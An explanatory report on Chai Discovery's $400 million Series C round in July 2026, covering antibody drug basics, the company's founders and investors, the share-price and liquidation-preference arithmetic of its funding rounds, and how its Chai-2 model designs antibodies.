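# Chai Discovery's $400 million Series C at a $3.8 billion valuation (July 2026)

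## Chai Discovery and the search for antibody drugs

On 14 July 2026 Chai Discovery, a San Francisco company that builds AI models for designing antibodies, announced that it had raised $400 million at a valuation of $3.8 billion. The venture capital firm Index Ventures led the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chai Discovery nabs $400M Series C as AI-designed antibodies reach Big Pharma* (2026). Chai was a little over two years old and had no drugs of its own.

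### What an antibody drug is

An antibody is an immune system protein that attaches to one specific molecule. During an infection, that molecule is usually on a virus or bacterium, and the antibody either blocks it or marks the invader for destruction. To make an antibody drug, drugmakers pick a molecule that plays a part in a disease, find an antibody that attaches to it, and grow identical copies, called monoclonal antibodies, in cultured cells.

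General Catalyst, one of Chai's backers, gives two familiar examples of antibody drugs in *Our Investment in Chai Discovery* (2025): Humira for autoimmune disease and Keytruda for cancer. Humira attaches to TNF, a signalling protein that drives inflammation, and keeps it from reaching its receptors. Keytruda attaches to PD-1, a protein on immune cells that restrains their activity, and keeps tumour cells from engaging it. US regulators have approved more than 150 monoclonal antibodies since the first in 1986, according to Hui's *Chai Discovery* (2026), a company profile from the research arm of the venture firm Contrary. Monoclonal antibodies made up roughly a quarter of new drug approvals in 2025. Hui reports that an antibody stays in the bloodstream for 10 to 21 days, while a conventional small-molecule drug often lasts a few hours. Patients therefore need fewer doses of an antibody, but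 they usually take it by injection or infusion because the gut would digest the protein.

An antibody drug's target, also called its antigen, is the molecule it is meant to attach to. Most targets are proteins, which are large compared with the area an antibody covers, so many different antibodies can attach to the same target in different places. The patch where an antibody attaches is called its epitope, and its location can determine what the drug does. For example, the breast cancer drugs trastuzumab and pertuzumab both attach to HER2, a growth receptor on tumour cells, but at separate epitopes. Unlike trastuzumab, pertuzumab covers the part of HER2 that pairs with neighbouring receptors, which is one reason doctors can usefully give the two together.

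An antibody has the shape of a Y, and the tips of its two arms do the attaching. Each tip carries six short loops, the complementarity-determining regions or CDRs, which touch the target and decide what the antibody binds. Most of the remaining protein varies little from one antibody to the next. This is why a laboratory can often work with a fragment:

- An scFv consists of the two protein segments that form one tip, joined by a short linker.
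- A VHH, or nanobody, is a single segment with three loops, a design that comes from the unusual antibodies of camels and llamas.
- A full-length antibody is the complete Y, the format of most antibody drugs.

Fragments are quicker to make and test, so early experiments tend to use them. A few have become drugs. Hui mentions brolucizumab, an scFv for an eye disease, and caplacizumab, which in 2019 became the first nanobody approved in the US.

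### Binding, affinity and developability

Binding is a matter of degree. Antibodies and targets constantly attach and come apart, and a good antibody spends more of its time attached. Affinity is the measure of this, and scientists express it as a concentration, the dissociation constant or KD. If free antibody surrounds the target at concentration C, the share of target sites that it occupies is

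C / (C + KD).

An antibody's KD is the concentration at which it occupies half of its target sites. A lower KD means tighter binding, so less antibody is needed to occupy the same share of sites. At a concentration of 9 nanomolar, an antibody with a KD of 1 nanomolar occupies 90% of the sites, while one with a KD of 100 nanomolar occupies about 8%.

Nanomolar means a billionth of a mole per litre, where a mole is the chemist's standard count of molecules. For a full-length antibody, 1 nanomolar is about 0.15 milligrams per litre of fluid, and 1 picomolar is a thousandth of that, or about 0.15 micrograms per litre. Approved antibodies commonly have affinities from the low nanomolar into the picomolar range, while the first binders from a search are often much weaker.

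An antibody can bind tightly and still fail as a product. It has to survive manufacture, storage and injection, and the field's word for this is developability. General Catalyst lists eight properties under that heading, which overlap enough to take in groups:

- Thermostability is the ability to keep its shape when warmed, and it bears on shelf life.
- Self-interaction and aggregation describe how far copies of the antibody stick to each other. Sticky copies form clumps, or make the liquid too thick to inject at the high doses that many antibodies need.
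- Polyreactivity is a tendency to bind things other than the target. Hydrophobicity, meaning water-repelling patches on the surface, makes both this and clumping more likely.
- Expression and purity concern how much antibody the producing cells yield, and how clean it is.
- Humanness is how closely the protein resembles natural human antibodies. A patient's immune system may attack one that looks foreign.

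### How drugmakers usually find antibodies

In the oldest method, researchers inject an animal such as a mouse with the target several times over a period of weeks. The animal's immune cells produce antibodies, and cells whose antibodies bind better outcompete the rest, so the average affinity rises. Researchers then collect those cells and look for the ones that make useful antibodies. In 1975 Georges Köhler and César Milstein found a way to fuse such cells with cancer cells, creating lines that keep growing and producing a single antibody. Researchers must adapt a mouse antibody for human patients, typically by transferring its loops onto a human framework. Some suppliers avoid this step by using engineered animals. OmniAb, for example, sells access to rats, mice and chickens that produce antibodies with human sequences.

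The other main route uses no animals. In phage display, researchers build a library of billions of antibody fragments, each on the surface of a bacteria-infecting virus that carries the fragment's gene. They pour the library over the target, wash away whatever doesn't stick, grow the remaining viruses in bacteria and repeat the cycle a few times. The genes in the final viruses give the sequences of the fragments that bind. Humira was developed using phage display. Yeast display works on the same principle, but with yeast cells. Researchers mix the cells with a fluorescent version of the target, and a sorting machine picks out the brightest. Yeast libraries are usually smaller, but the brightness indicates affinity during sorting.

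Both routes search among antibodies that already exist, in a mouse or in a test tube. Even a very large library contains only a small fraction of the possible antibodies. An antibody has six loops, and each position in a loop can have any of 20 amino acids. A single loop of ten positions therefore allows about ten trillion sequences, a hundred times the size of a library of a hundred billion antibodies.

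The search also gives researchers little control over which epitope an antibody binds. An immunised mouse makes antibodies against whichever parts of the target provoke its immune system most, and it may respond poorly to a human protein that closely resembles one of its own. A display experiment selects the fragments that bind most strongly, regardless of where they bind. Researchers can steer the selection, for example by covering unwanted parts of the target with another molecule or discarding fragments that still bind when the desired epitope is altered. These methods only work if the library already contains a fragment that binds the desired epitope.

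Researchers then improve a first binder by repeatedly mutating it, testing the variants and keeping the best. But the antibody's properties interact, so a change that tightens binding may also make it clump. In GEN's *Chai’s the Limit for AI Antibody Designer After $130M Series B Funding*, Joshua Meier, Chai's chief executive, complained that such step-by-step changes can produce a molecule that still lacks some of the properties a drug needs.

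Estimates of how long this takes vary. Hui puts the discovery cycle at 12 to 24 months. In *Chai Discovery’s Bitter Lesson*, an interview by Sequoia Capital, another Chai investor, Meier guessed about nine months. Difficult cases take much longer. *The BioAI Phase Shift*, Latent Space's notes to a podcast with Chai staff, describes many years of trial and error for an antibody that has to set off one precise chain of events in a cell. These figures cover only the search for a molecule, before any testing in patients.

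### Designing an antibody from scratch

De novo design reverses the order. Scientists first choose a target and an epitope, and a computer model then generates new antibody sequences to fit, without starting from a known binder. A laboratory orders DNA for a handful of these sequences, has cells produce the proteins, and measures whether they bind. This is practical partly because DNA is cheap. Hui puts the price at about $0.30 per base in 2025, down from $25 in 1999. At the 2025 price, the gene for one scFv, roughly 750 bases long, costs around $225.

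Designing antibodies by computer is an older idea than Chai, but for a long time it worked too rarely to replace screening. Meier told Sequoia Capital that when the company started, about one in a thousand computer-designed antibodies bound its target in the laboratory. At that hit rate (the share of tested designs that bind) of 0.1%, a team still has to make and test thousands of molecules to find a few that work, and for many targets it finds none.

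Chai co-founder Matthew McPartlon said on the Latent Space podcast that he judges progress first by whether a model can beat a mouse, and then by whether it can do what mice can't. Chai's announcement of its 2025 funding round cited his account of a company that had spent more than three years and over $5 million on a problem. Chai's model led to an experimentally validated solution within two weeks. The announcement names neither the company nor the target, so the claim is hard to assess. The two weeks also can't be compared directly with Hui's 12 to 24 months, because a confirmed binder may still need a good deal of work before it is a drug candidate. Hui estimates that Chai's whole process takes four to eight weeks.

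In Oak HC/FT's *Why Pharma's Biggest Names Are Betting on Chai Discovery's AI Design Platform* (2026), Meier said he expected laboratory experiments to continue but to shift from the initial search to checking a small number of stronger candidates.

### The company and its founders

Meier, Jack Dent, McPartlon and Jacques Boitreaud founded Chai in March 2024. The name combines "chemistry" and "AI".

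Meier studied computer science and chemistry at Harvard and joined OpenAI in 2018, around the time of its first GPT language models. The work made him wonder whether a model that learns English could also learn the sequences of DNA and proteins. He then moved to Meta, where he co-led the development of ESM1, an early language model trained on protein sequences, and later to Absci, a company that engineers antibodies with AI, where he became chief AI officer. McPartlon came from pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, and switched to protein structure prediction during his doctorate. At Absci he was the technical lead for de novo antibody design. Dent, the company's president, met Meier in a computer science class at Harvard and later led product and engineering teams at the payments company Stripe. Boitreaud worked on AI for small-molecule drugs at Aqemia. According to Index Ventures'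 *Transforming Biology From Science To Engineering*, McPartlon now leads research at Chai and Boitreaud leads applied science.

Chai grew out of a set of research results and a long-running conversation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The results, which McPartlon showed Meier at his house, concerned predicting how an antibody and its target fit together. Many researchers thought that problem out of reach because so few antibody structures were available to learn from, but the founders reasoned that designing an antibody required first being able to predict its structure. According to Hui, Altman had wanted Meier for a protein company that OpenAI would spin out, but Meier had thought the technology immature. Meier and Dent resumed the conversation in 2024, and OpenAI became one of Chai's first investors.

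The company has stayed small. GEN reported about 25 staff at the end of 2025, and Hui reported 31 in April 2026. By October, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 put the number at nearly 40 (*OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板*, 2026). Almost all were researchers and scientists, with a small business development group and no sales force. Dent told Oak HC/FT that well over half the team has no background in biology. Mikael Dolsten, formerly chief scientific officer of Pfizer, joined the board in 2025.

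Chai describes its goal as a computer-aided design suite for molecules, similar to the drafting software that engineers use. A scientist would state the properties a molecule should have, and the software would produce a molecule to match. Drugmakers pay to run Chai's models in their own research, and some also commission a version trained on their private data. Unlike most companies in AI drug discovery, Chai has no drug candidates of its own. When it hired the antibody engineer Andy Yeung, Meier recalled in the Sequoia Capital interview, people asked whether the company had changed course and begun making drugs.

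### Models and funding rounds

- September 2024: a seed round of about $30 million, which the company made public in Chai Discovery's *Announcing our first fundraise* (2024) together with Chai-1, an open-source model that predicts the structure of molecules.
- June 2025: Chai-2, the company's first model for designing antibodies.
- August 2025: a Series A round of $70 million.
- December 2025: a Series B round of $130 million, at a valuation of $1.3 billion.
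- June 2026: Chai-3, which first came to light when Pfizer licensed it, as Quartz reported.
- July 2026: the Series C round of $400 million, at a valuation of $3.8 billion.

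## The financing round and its arithmetic

Chai disclosed little about the Series C. IntuitionLabs' *Chai Discovery Series C Valuation Hits $3.8B in 2026* (2026), a consultancy report, quotes the announcement, which gave the price as "$400 million at a $3.8 billion valuation" and named four firms, Index Ventures, Kleiner Perkins, Sequoia Capital and Dimension. *Chai Discovery IPO*, from Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, includes share prices that neither Chai nor its investors announced. It draws on certificates of incorporation, the legal filings in which a company sets out its classes of shares. One field wrongly gives Chai's founding year as 2004.

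### Who invested

In a venture round, the lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms, and the others join on the same terms. SiliconANGLE names Index as the lead, joined by Kleiner Perkins, Sequoia and Dimension, while Fenwick, the law firm that represented Chai, lists all four as leads. Dimension had invested since the seed round, and the other three were new investors. The size of each firm's investment isn't public, but IntuitionLabs quotes Dimension's founder Zavain Dar calling Dimension's the largest cheque the firm had ever written.

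The other investors were:

- New: Bain Capital Ventures, Battery Ventures, Baillie Gifford, BDT & MSD, Sapphire Ventures and Avra Capital.
- Returning: OpenAI, Thrive Capital, Oak HC/FT, Menlo Ventures, General Catalyst, Glade Brook, Avenir, Lachy Groom and Yosemite.

OpenAI, Thrive and Dimension appear in Forge's investor lists for all four rounds. SiliconANGLE's *AI medical research startup Chai Discovery raises $130M in funding* (2025) notes that Thrive is also one of OpenAI's largest investors. OpenAI's rival Anthropic has a smaller connection, because Menlo led the Series A partly through its Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic.

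Partners at Index Ventures, Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia all cited large drugmakers' use of Chai's models as a reason for investing, according to Fierce Biotech's *Chai brews up $400M series C to fuel AI molecule models*. Index has also invested in Cradle, which engineers proteins with AI, and Menlo, another Chai backer, has invested in Xaira, an AI drug developer.

Pennic (2026), in *Chai Discovery Raises $400M to Accelerate AI-Driven Molecular Design Platform*, called the round "heavily oversubscribed", meaning that investors offered more money than Chai accepted. IntuitionLabs traces the phrase to Chai. The company hasn't said how much more investors offered.

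### What the money is for

Fenwick says Chai will use the money for more data, more computing power to train its models, and more engineers. Fierce Biotech noted that Chai itself had said little beyond wanting to "further accelerate progress". The stated purposes of the earlier rounds were about as general. The Series A was to develop the platform, and the Series B was to speed up research and product development and expand sales efforts.

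The round is very large for the size of the company. Chai had nearly 40 employees in October 2026, so it raised about $10 million per employee. Even if each one cost $1 million a year, a deliberately high guess, staff would cost $40 million a year, a tenth of the round. Unless Chai plans to hire on a completely different scale, most of the money will have to go on data and computing or stay unspent for years. Chai hasn't published a budget or said how much it had left from the Series B.

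The listed uses of the money don't include drug trials. Jack Dent, Chai's president, told Oak HC/FT that taking a single drug through trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the company would rather spend that money on its models and products. By that estimate, the $400 million might pay for trials of one or two drugs.

### How a priced round works

In a priced round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. Existing shareholders keep the same number of shares, but each holds a smaller percentage of a company that now has more money.

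The two sides usually negotiate over the pre-money valuation, which is the price they put on the company before the new cash arrives. The rest is arithmetic:

price per share = pre-money valuation / number of shares before the round

new shares = money raised / price per share

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + money raised

The number of shares here is the "fully diluted" count. It includes employees' stock options and usually the option pool, which is stock the company has set aside for future staff. It also treats every preferred share as if its owner had converted it into common stock.

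Forge lists a Series C price of $178.05 per share and a post-money valuation of $3.8 billion, which imply about 21.3 million shares after the round. It also lists 2,246,583 Series C shares, worth $400 million at that price. These new shares make up 10.5% of the company ($400 million divided by $3.8 billion). Before the round there were about 19.1 million shares, worth $3.4 billion at the new price.

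All of this depends on $3.8 billion being the post-money valuation, which the sentence IntuitionLabs quotes from Chai's announcement doesn't specify. If $3.8 billion were the value before the investment, the company would be worth $4.2 billion afterwards and the new shares would make up 9.5% of it. Forge labels the figure post-money and describes it as an estimate based on the certificates, and venture firms usually quote valuations that way. The share price rose by a factor of 2.63 between the Series B and the Series C, which fits about equally well whether both rounds' headline valuations are post-money or both are pre-money. Post-money is still much more likely, partly because of a report published in June.

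### The June talks

On 4 June 2026 Forbes reported that Chai was in talks to raise $400 million at a $3.4 billion valuation and hadn't yet chosen a lead investor. Six weeks later the company announced that it had raised $400 million at a $3.8 billion valuation. IntuitionLabs concluded that the valuation had gone up during the negotiations and pointed out that Chai had announced a collaboration with Novartis the day before the round.

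A simpler explanation is that the $3.4 billion valuation in June was pre-money. Adding the $400 million Chai was raising would then give $3.8 billion, with no change in the price per share.

IntuitionLabs would be right if the June figure was already post-money. The pre-money valuation would then have been $3.0 billion, or about $157 per share, and the final price would have been 13% higher. But the two figures probably describe the same price, because they differ by the size of the round. Strong demand could have raised the price, but it would be quite a coincidence if that produced the same difference.

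### The price from seed to Series C

Forge's record of the four rounds is below. The last column is the number of new shares divided by the total number of shares that Forge's price and valuation imply.

| Round | Date | Money raised | Price per share | Post-money valuation | New shares as part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | September 2024 | $20.2 million | $8.51 | $150 million | 13% |
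| Series A | August 2025 | $70 million | $33.65 and $11.98 | $550 million | 15% |
| Series B | December 2025 | $130 million | $67.66 | $1.3 billion | 10% |
| Series C | July 2026 | $400 million | $178.05 | $3.8 billion | 10.5% |

News coverage focused on the valuation. The Next Web's *Chai Discovery raises $400M at $3.8bn* (2026) reported that the round had tripled Chai's value in seven months. The headline valuation rose 2.9 times, from $1.3 billion to $3.8 billion, but $400 million of the increase is the new investors' cash. The price of a share bought in December rose 2.6 times, from $67.66 to $178.05. The headline valuation also rose faster than the share price between the Series A and the Series B, increasing 2.4 times while the main share price doubled.

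A larger option pool can widen this gap. Investors often ask a company to enlarge its pool before they buy, and the extra shares count towards the pre-money total, which lowers the price of every share. If Chai had added a million shares to its pool just before the Series C, the same $3.4 billion pre-money valuation would have covered about 20.1 million shares instead of 19.1 million, and the price would have been close to $169. Chai doesn't seem to have enlarged its pool this much, since Forge's figures imply 19.2 million shares after the Series B and 19.1 million just before the Series C. But the valuations are rounded, so the pool could have grown by a few percent without showing up in these figures.

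Sources disagree on the size of the seed round. Chai has put it at about $30 million, which is consistent with the $100 million in total funding the company reported after its $70 million Series A. With that figure, the four rounds add up to $630 million, the total SiliconANGLE gives. Forge lists the seed round at $20.17 million, which brings its total to $620.17 million. Nasdaq Private Market's *Chai Discovery Stock* also lists the seed round at $20 million.

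The two Series A prices may explain part of the difference. Forge lists $62.86 million of shares at $33.65 each and another $7.14 million at $11.98, both on the same day. Startups often raise money between rounds under agreements that convert it into shares at the next round, at a discount or a capped price, and those cheaper shares usually get their own series. If that happened here, Chai received about $7 million of the Series A earlier. It may also have counted that money in the $30 million seed, in which case the $630 million total includes it twice. This is a guess based on the prices, and it would leave about $3 million of the difference unexplained.

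*Revolutionizing Antibody Design with AI* (2025), the post by lead investor Menlo Ventures, doesn't give the $550 million valuation for the Series A. The closest thing to a first-hand source is Forge's estimate from the certificates. Forge's $150 million valuation for the seed round looks less reliable because it implies 17.6 million shares in 2024, more than the 16.3 million implied after the Series A, even though Chai issued new shares in between. Either the company cancelled some shares or one of the estimates is inaccurate.

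Shares that early investors bought for $8.51 each in September 2024 were worth about 21 times as much at the Series C price. The investors can't easily sell them, since Chai isn't listed on a stock exchange and sales of private shares often need the company's consent.

### What the investors bought

Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which comes with rights that the common stock held by founders and employees lacks. The most important one here is the liquidation preference, which lets investors take a fixed sum from the proceeds of the company's sale or closure before common shareholders get anything.

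Forge lists the same basic terms for all of Chai's preferred shares:

- The preference is 1.0x, so investors can claim back what they paid and no more.
- It is non-participating. Investors must choose between taking their money back and converting to common stock to share in the proceeds. They can't do both.
- Every series has the same rank, so Series C investors don't get paid ahead of seed investors.
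- Each preferred share converts into one common share.
- The listed dividend rate is zero.

These terms are fairly plain, but they matter if the company's value falls. Suppose a buyer paid $2 billion for Chai. Series C investors own 10.5% of the shares, so converting would give them about $210 million. They would instead take back their $400 million, losing nothing even though Chai had lost almost half its value. That would leave $1.6 billion for the other 19.1 million shares, or about $84 each. The earlier investors all paid less than that per share, so they would convert.

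The difference is bigger at a sale price of $1 billion. Series C and Series B investors would take their money back, and so would most of the Series A. Each common share would get about $27, compared with $47 if every share received the same amount. Series C investors gain from converting to common stock only if the company sells for more than $3.8 billion.

### Why a headline valuation can exceed what the shares are worth

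The $3.8 billion valuation is the price of a Series C share multiplied by the total number of shares. By Forge's count, investors hold about 9 million preferred shares, or 42% of the company. The other 58%, roughly 12.3 million shares, consists of founders' and employees' shares, options, and the option pool. The valuation therefore includes about $2.2 billion of common stock and options, priced as if they had the same protections as Series C shares. Some of these shares may not exist yet, because the company hasn't granted the options.

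A made-up example gives an idea of the effect. Say Chai has three equally likely futures, and ignore the time it takes to get there:

| Outcome | Series C share | Common share |
|---|---|---|
| Chai fails and is worth nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Chai sells for $2 billion | $178 | $84 |
| Chai sells for $7.6 billion | $356 | $356 |
| Average | $178 | $147 |

For someone who believed these odds, $178.05 would be a fair price for a Series C share. But under the same odds the whole company is worth $3.2 billion on average, so the $3.8 billion headline valuation is 19% too high. The gap comes entirely from the middle outcome, where the preference protects the new investors and the other shareholders bear the loss. If everyone were certain that Chai would sell for more than $3.8 billion, the preference would be worthless and there would be no gap.

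*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, 2020) estimates the fair value of 135 American unicorns, which are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. It uses the share terms in their legal filings to calculate what each class of share was worth, given the price of the latest round. The reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value by these estimates, and almost half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion.

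The 48% doesn't apply directly to Chai, because many companies in the study had given their latest investors stronger rights than Forge lists for Chai. At 30% of the companies studied, the newest investors were paid before all the others, and 15% had guaranteed investors a certain return if the company went public. Chai's newest investors rank equally with the rest. Its gap is probably smaller than the average, although the size also depends on how uncertain a company's future is, and Chai's is very uncertain.

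### What remains undisclosed

Forge covers only the basic terms. Several others could change what the Series C price means:

- Protection in a stock market listing. Preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company goes public, which ends the liquidation preference. Some investors negotiate extra shares if the listing price is too low, or a right to block the listing.
- Protection against a cheaper later round. Investors commonly get a better conversion rate if the company later sells shares for less than they paid.
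- Control. Chai hasn't said whether Index or any other new investor received a board seat, or which decisions need investors' approval.
- Timing. Companies sometimes receive part of the money only after they reach agreed goals.
- Sales by existing shareholders. The Series C shares on Forge's list account for the full $400 million, so any purchase of shares from founders or employees would have come on top.

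In August 2026, Forge described activity in Chai's shares as limited and had no market price for them, so there has been little trading since the round to compare its price with. In October, 华尔街见闻 still gave $3.8 billion as the latest valuation.

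## How Chai's models design an antibody

Chai has published much more about Chai-2, its first model for designing antibodies, than about its successor, Chai-3. The main source is the company's technical report *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (Boitreaud, Dent, Geisz and colleagues, 2025). "Zero-shot" means that Chai didn't first train or tune the model on laboratory results for the target. A 24-well plate is a small laboratory tray that can hold the 20 or so designs from one run.

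A run has four steps:

1. A scientist gives the model the structure of the target, up to four points on the epitope, and an antibody framework.
2. The design submodule, Chai-2d, generates candidate antibodies.
3. The folding submodule, Chai-2f, assesses the candidates by predicting how each one fits together with the target.
4. A ranking step picks up to 20 designs for the laboratory.

The computing takes about a day and the laboratory work about two weeks.

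### The inputs

The target structure is a list of the positions of the target's atoms. In Chai's tests, it came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists have determined by experiment.

The epitope input is one to four residues, which are single amino acids in a protein chain. An epitope usually covers 15 or more residues, so the input marks only its location, and the model determines its exact outline. For the tests, Boitreaud and colleagues picked the residues at random from the area where each target is known to bind a protein other than an antibody. This kept them from choosing easy epitopes by hand. It also means that every epitope in the test was somewhere at least one natural protein can bind.

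The framework is the part of the antibody outside the CDRs. Chai-2 starts from one of the five most common frameworks among VHH drugs, or one of the five most common among drugs with both segments of an scFv. It keeps the framework's sequence unchanged and designs only the CDRs. Many drugs already use these frameworks, so there is some reason to hope the new antibody will be practical to make. The model gets no information about how an antibody might sit on the target.

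Chai published its complete inputs only for easier tests on miniproteins, small binding proteins that aren't antibodies. For PD-L1, the molecule that binds PD-1 on immune cells, the researchers gave the model residues 17 to 132 of one chain from a known structure, marked residues 56, 115 and 123 as the binding site, and asked for a binder 40 to 120 amino acids long. For an antibody, they specify a framework instead of a length range.

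A scientist can also enter several targets at once. In one run, Chai's researchers entered the human and cynomolgus monkey versions of a protein and asked for antibodies that bind both. Drugmakers often want this so they can test the same antibody for safety in monkeys before giving it to people.

### Generating the loops

For each CDR, Chai-2d generates the number of amino acids, their sequence and the positions of all their atoms. Length matters because a long loop can reach into a recess in the target, while a short one suits a flatter surface.

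Earlier methods usually split the design into two problems. One model generated the backbone, the chain of atoms that runs through every protein, and another chose amino acids that would fold into that shape. Matthew McPartlon, who leads research at Chai, told Sequoia Capital that researchers studied the second problem separately in 2021 and 2022, before diffusion models let them generate structure and sequence together. The drawback is that much of the binding depends on side chains, the groups of atoms that differ from one amino acid to the next. A model that generates only the backbone has to position the loop before the second model has chosen the side chains that will touch the target.

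Generating everything together is awkward because the choice of amino acid determines which atoms exist. Not counting hydrogen, glycine's side chain has no atoms and tryptophan's has ten. The Chai report cites *An all-atom protein generative model* (Chu et al., 2024) as one basis for its design model. Chu's model tracks positions for all the possible side chains at once and uses those of whichever amino acid currently seems best. Chai hasn't said whether Chai-2d does the same.

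### Diffusion

Chai-2d is very likely a diffusion model, though Chai hasn't said so outright. Chu's model and the folding submodule both use diffusion, and McPartlon credits diffusion with the first computer-generated proteins that looked realistic. Kevin Wu, a founding engineer at Chai, built what McPartlon believes was the first protein diffusion model. Chai hasn't published its training objective, so the explanation below describes how diffusion works in general.

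To train a diffusion model, researchers take a known structure and damage it by moving every atom a random distance. A neural network then estimates where the atoms were before. The researchers repeat this with many structures and many levels of damage, from a slight blur to complete disorder, and adjust the network to reduce

average of ‖D(x + σε, σ, c) − x‖²

In this formula, x is the list of original atom positions, ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, σ sets the amount of damage, and D is the network. The letter c is the information the researchers leave undamaged, which for a binder would include the target and the epitope. The double bars and the square denote the sum of squared errors over all atoms. Working systems usually give some damage levels more weight than others and add further terms.

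To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and repairs it in steps. A very small example has a single atom. Suppose that in the training structures this atom sits 1 ångström to the left or 1 ångström to the right of a centre line, equally often. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart.) Call these positions −1 and +1. For this case the estimate with the smallest average error has an exact formula, tanh(position / σ²). Generation starts at a random position, say 2, with σ at 3:

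| Damage level σ | Position of the atom | Estimate of the original position |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.99 | |

After each estimate, the atom moves part of the way towards it. Going from σ = 3 to σ = 1 removes two-thirds of the damage, so the atom moves two-thirds of the way from 2.00 to the estimate of 0.22, landing at 0.81. The last step moves the atom all the way to its estimate, which is almost exactly +1.

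A single big repair would have left the atom at 0.22, where no training structure has an atom. When the damage is heavy, the estimate with the smallest error is an average of all the plausible answers, and averaging two good structures usually produces a bad one. Small steps let the process settle on one plausible structure. McPartlon gave a similar reason for the method's success. The main earlier approach, the variational autoencoder, had to turn proteins into random-looking numbers and back in one step, which he called a much harder task than repeatedly making a broken protein slightly better.

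The result also depends on the starting point. The same procedure ends at −1 if it starts at −2. A real run has many atoms and far more than two possible outcomes, so different random starts give different antibodies for the same epitope.

### Checking and ranking the designs

Chai-2f predicts how a designed antibody and its target would fit together. The Chai-2 report describes Chai-2f's role only as assessing the designs. In protein design generally, researchers give a folding model the new sequence and compare the predicted arrangement with the one the design model generated. If the prediction puts the antibody somewhere else or has a low confidence score, they discard the design.

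The report also leaves out how the ranking works and how many candidates Chai-2d generates for each target. This makes the laboratory results harder to interpret, because the hit rate depends on the selection as well as on the design model.

Suppose that Chai-2d generates 1,000 candidates, of which 10 would bind. If the check lets through 60% of the binders and 2% of the others, 26 designs remain, of which 23% bind. A weaker check that lets through 30% of the binders and 4% of the others leaves 43 designs, of which 7% bind. As this invented example shows, a better folding model could triple the hit rate without any change to the design model.

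The check isn't fully independent, because both submodules come from the same company and learned largely from the same archive of structures. They may therefore share some errors. If both are wrong about a target in the same way, a bad design passes the check, and only laboratory testing can catch it.

### How accurate the predicted structures are

Chai measures its folding models with DockQ, a score that Sankar Basu and Björn Wallner introduced in 2016. It compares the predicted structure of two joined proteins with the real one, and runs from 0 to 1:

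DockQ = (F + 1 / (1 + (i/1.5)²) + 1 / (1 + (L/8.5)²)) / 3

- F is the share of the real contacts between the two proteins that the prediction reproduces.
- i is the error in the backbone around the interface, where the proteins touch, in ångströms.
- L is the error in the position of the smaller protein's backbone after lining up the larger one, also in ångströms.

A prediction with 85% of the contacts, an interface error of 0.7 and a position error of 2.5 scores 0.86. One with 60% of the contacts, an interface error of 1.5 and a position error of 5 scores 0.61. By convention, scores are acceptable from 0.23, medium from 0.49 and high from 0.8. Chai considers scores above 0.8 close to experimental accuracy.

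Chai-2 reached that level for 34% of antibody-target interfaces, compared with 17% for Chai-1. The test set had 255 interfaces from 152 structures, all released between May 2022 and January 2023, after the training data ended. Chai also removed interfaces that closely resembled the training data. With a sample of this size, chance could shift each percentage by five or six points, which is too little to explain the improvement. Some of the improvement may come from the settings, because Chai-2 refined each prediction over ten rounds and Chai-1 over three.

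Both models used templates, which are known structures of similar proteins. Without them, Chai-2's lead was about threefold. Chai-2 did much better when the researchers gave it four epitope residues. The share of highly accurate predictions then rose above 40% with templates and was 32% without. These figures are more relevant to design, because the scientist chooses the epitope in advance.

Chai couldn't compare its model with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, whose licence restricts commercial use. Chai did test the older AlphaFold 2.3, which sometimes had an unfair advantage because its templates included the exact protein it was predicting.

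A more basic limitation for design is that the DockQ test doesn't measure whether a folding model can tell antibodies that bind from ones that don't. All of its examples are real antibodies that bind, and the model only has to predict how. A model used for design must do both, because most newly designed antibodies don't bind at all.

### Why a wrong structure spoils the design

Boitreaud and colleagues suspect that the success of their designs depends strongly on the accuracy of the predicted structures. Proteins bind to each other partly through hydrogen bonds, in which two atoms usually sit only about 3 ångströms apart. Suppose the contact area is 30 ångströms across and the antibody is tilted 10 degrees from its predicted position. Atoms at the edge of the contact area, 15 ångströms from the centre, are then about 2.6 ångströms out of place. Some bonds in the design can't form, and elsewhere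 atoms may collide.

Errors in the predicted structure also lead to worse choices of amino acids. A model might put a positively charged amino acid in a loop because the predicted structure has a negative charge opposite it. If that part of the loop faces an oily patch instead, the charge makes binding worse. Each later choice takes the earlier ones into account, so one mistake can affect the whole loop.

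Antibodies are especially prone to this because their CDRs are flexible. Miniproteins mostly consist of rigid coils and sheets, which are easier to predict. Chai's researchers think this probably explains why their miniprotein designs bind more often and more tightly. They expect the share of targets within reach to grow as folding models improve, perhaps in proportion. That is plausible, but nobody outside Chai can check it because the company hasn't published a test in which it changed only the folding model.

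In June 2025, Chai had measured whether its designs bound their targets, but it could do little to confirm their predicted structures and noted that it still needed experiments to establish where they bound. A later preprint from the company, *Drug-like antibody design against challenging targets with atomic precision*, reports that structures determined in the laboratory closely matched the predictions.

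### What the models learned from

Chai's models learned from three kinds of data.

Scientists have been depositing experimentally determined structures in the Protein Data Bank since the 1970s, and it now holds more than 200,000. McPartlon told Sequoia Capital that structure prediction and design wouldn't exist without it. Only a small fraction of the structures show antibodies attached to their targets.

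**Protein sequences.** Reading a protein's sequence is far easier than determining its structure, and public databases hold enormous numbers of sequences. Researchers use them to train protein language models, which are similar to the models behind chatbots. During training, the model learns to fill in amino acids that have been hidden from a sequence. The right answer depends on which other amino acids are nearby in the folded protein, so the model has to learn a lot about structure even though it is not trained on structures. ESM1, which Meier co-led at Meta, was an early example. Chai-2f takes numerical descriptions of each amino acid from such models as an input. It also compares the protein with related sequences from other species.

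**Predicted structures.** Researchers can run a good folding model on the sequence databases and train the next model on its predictions. Chai-2f learned partly from predicted structures. McPartlon described this as a cycle in which better models make better training data. A model's mistakes can also get into the next model's training data. Developers reduce this risk by keeping only high-confidence predictions, but these tend to be for easier proteins, which limits how much the new model can learn.

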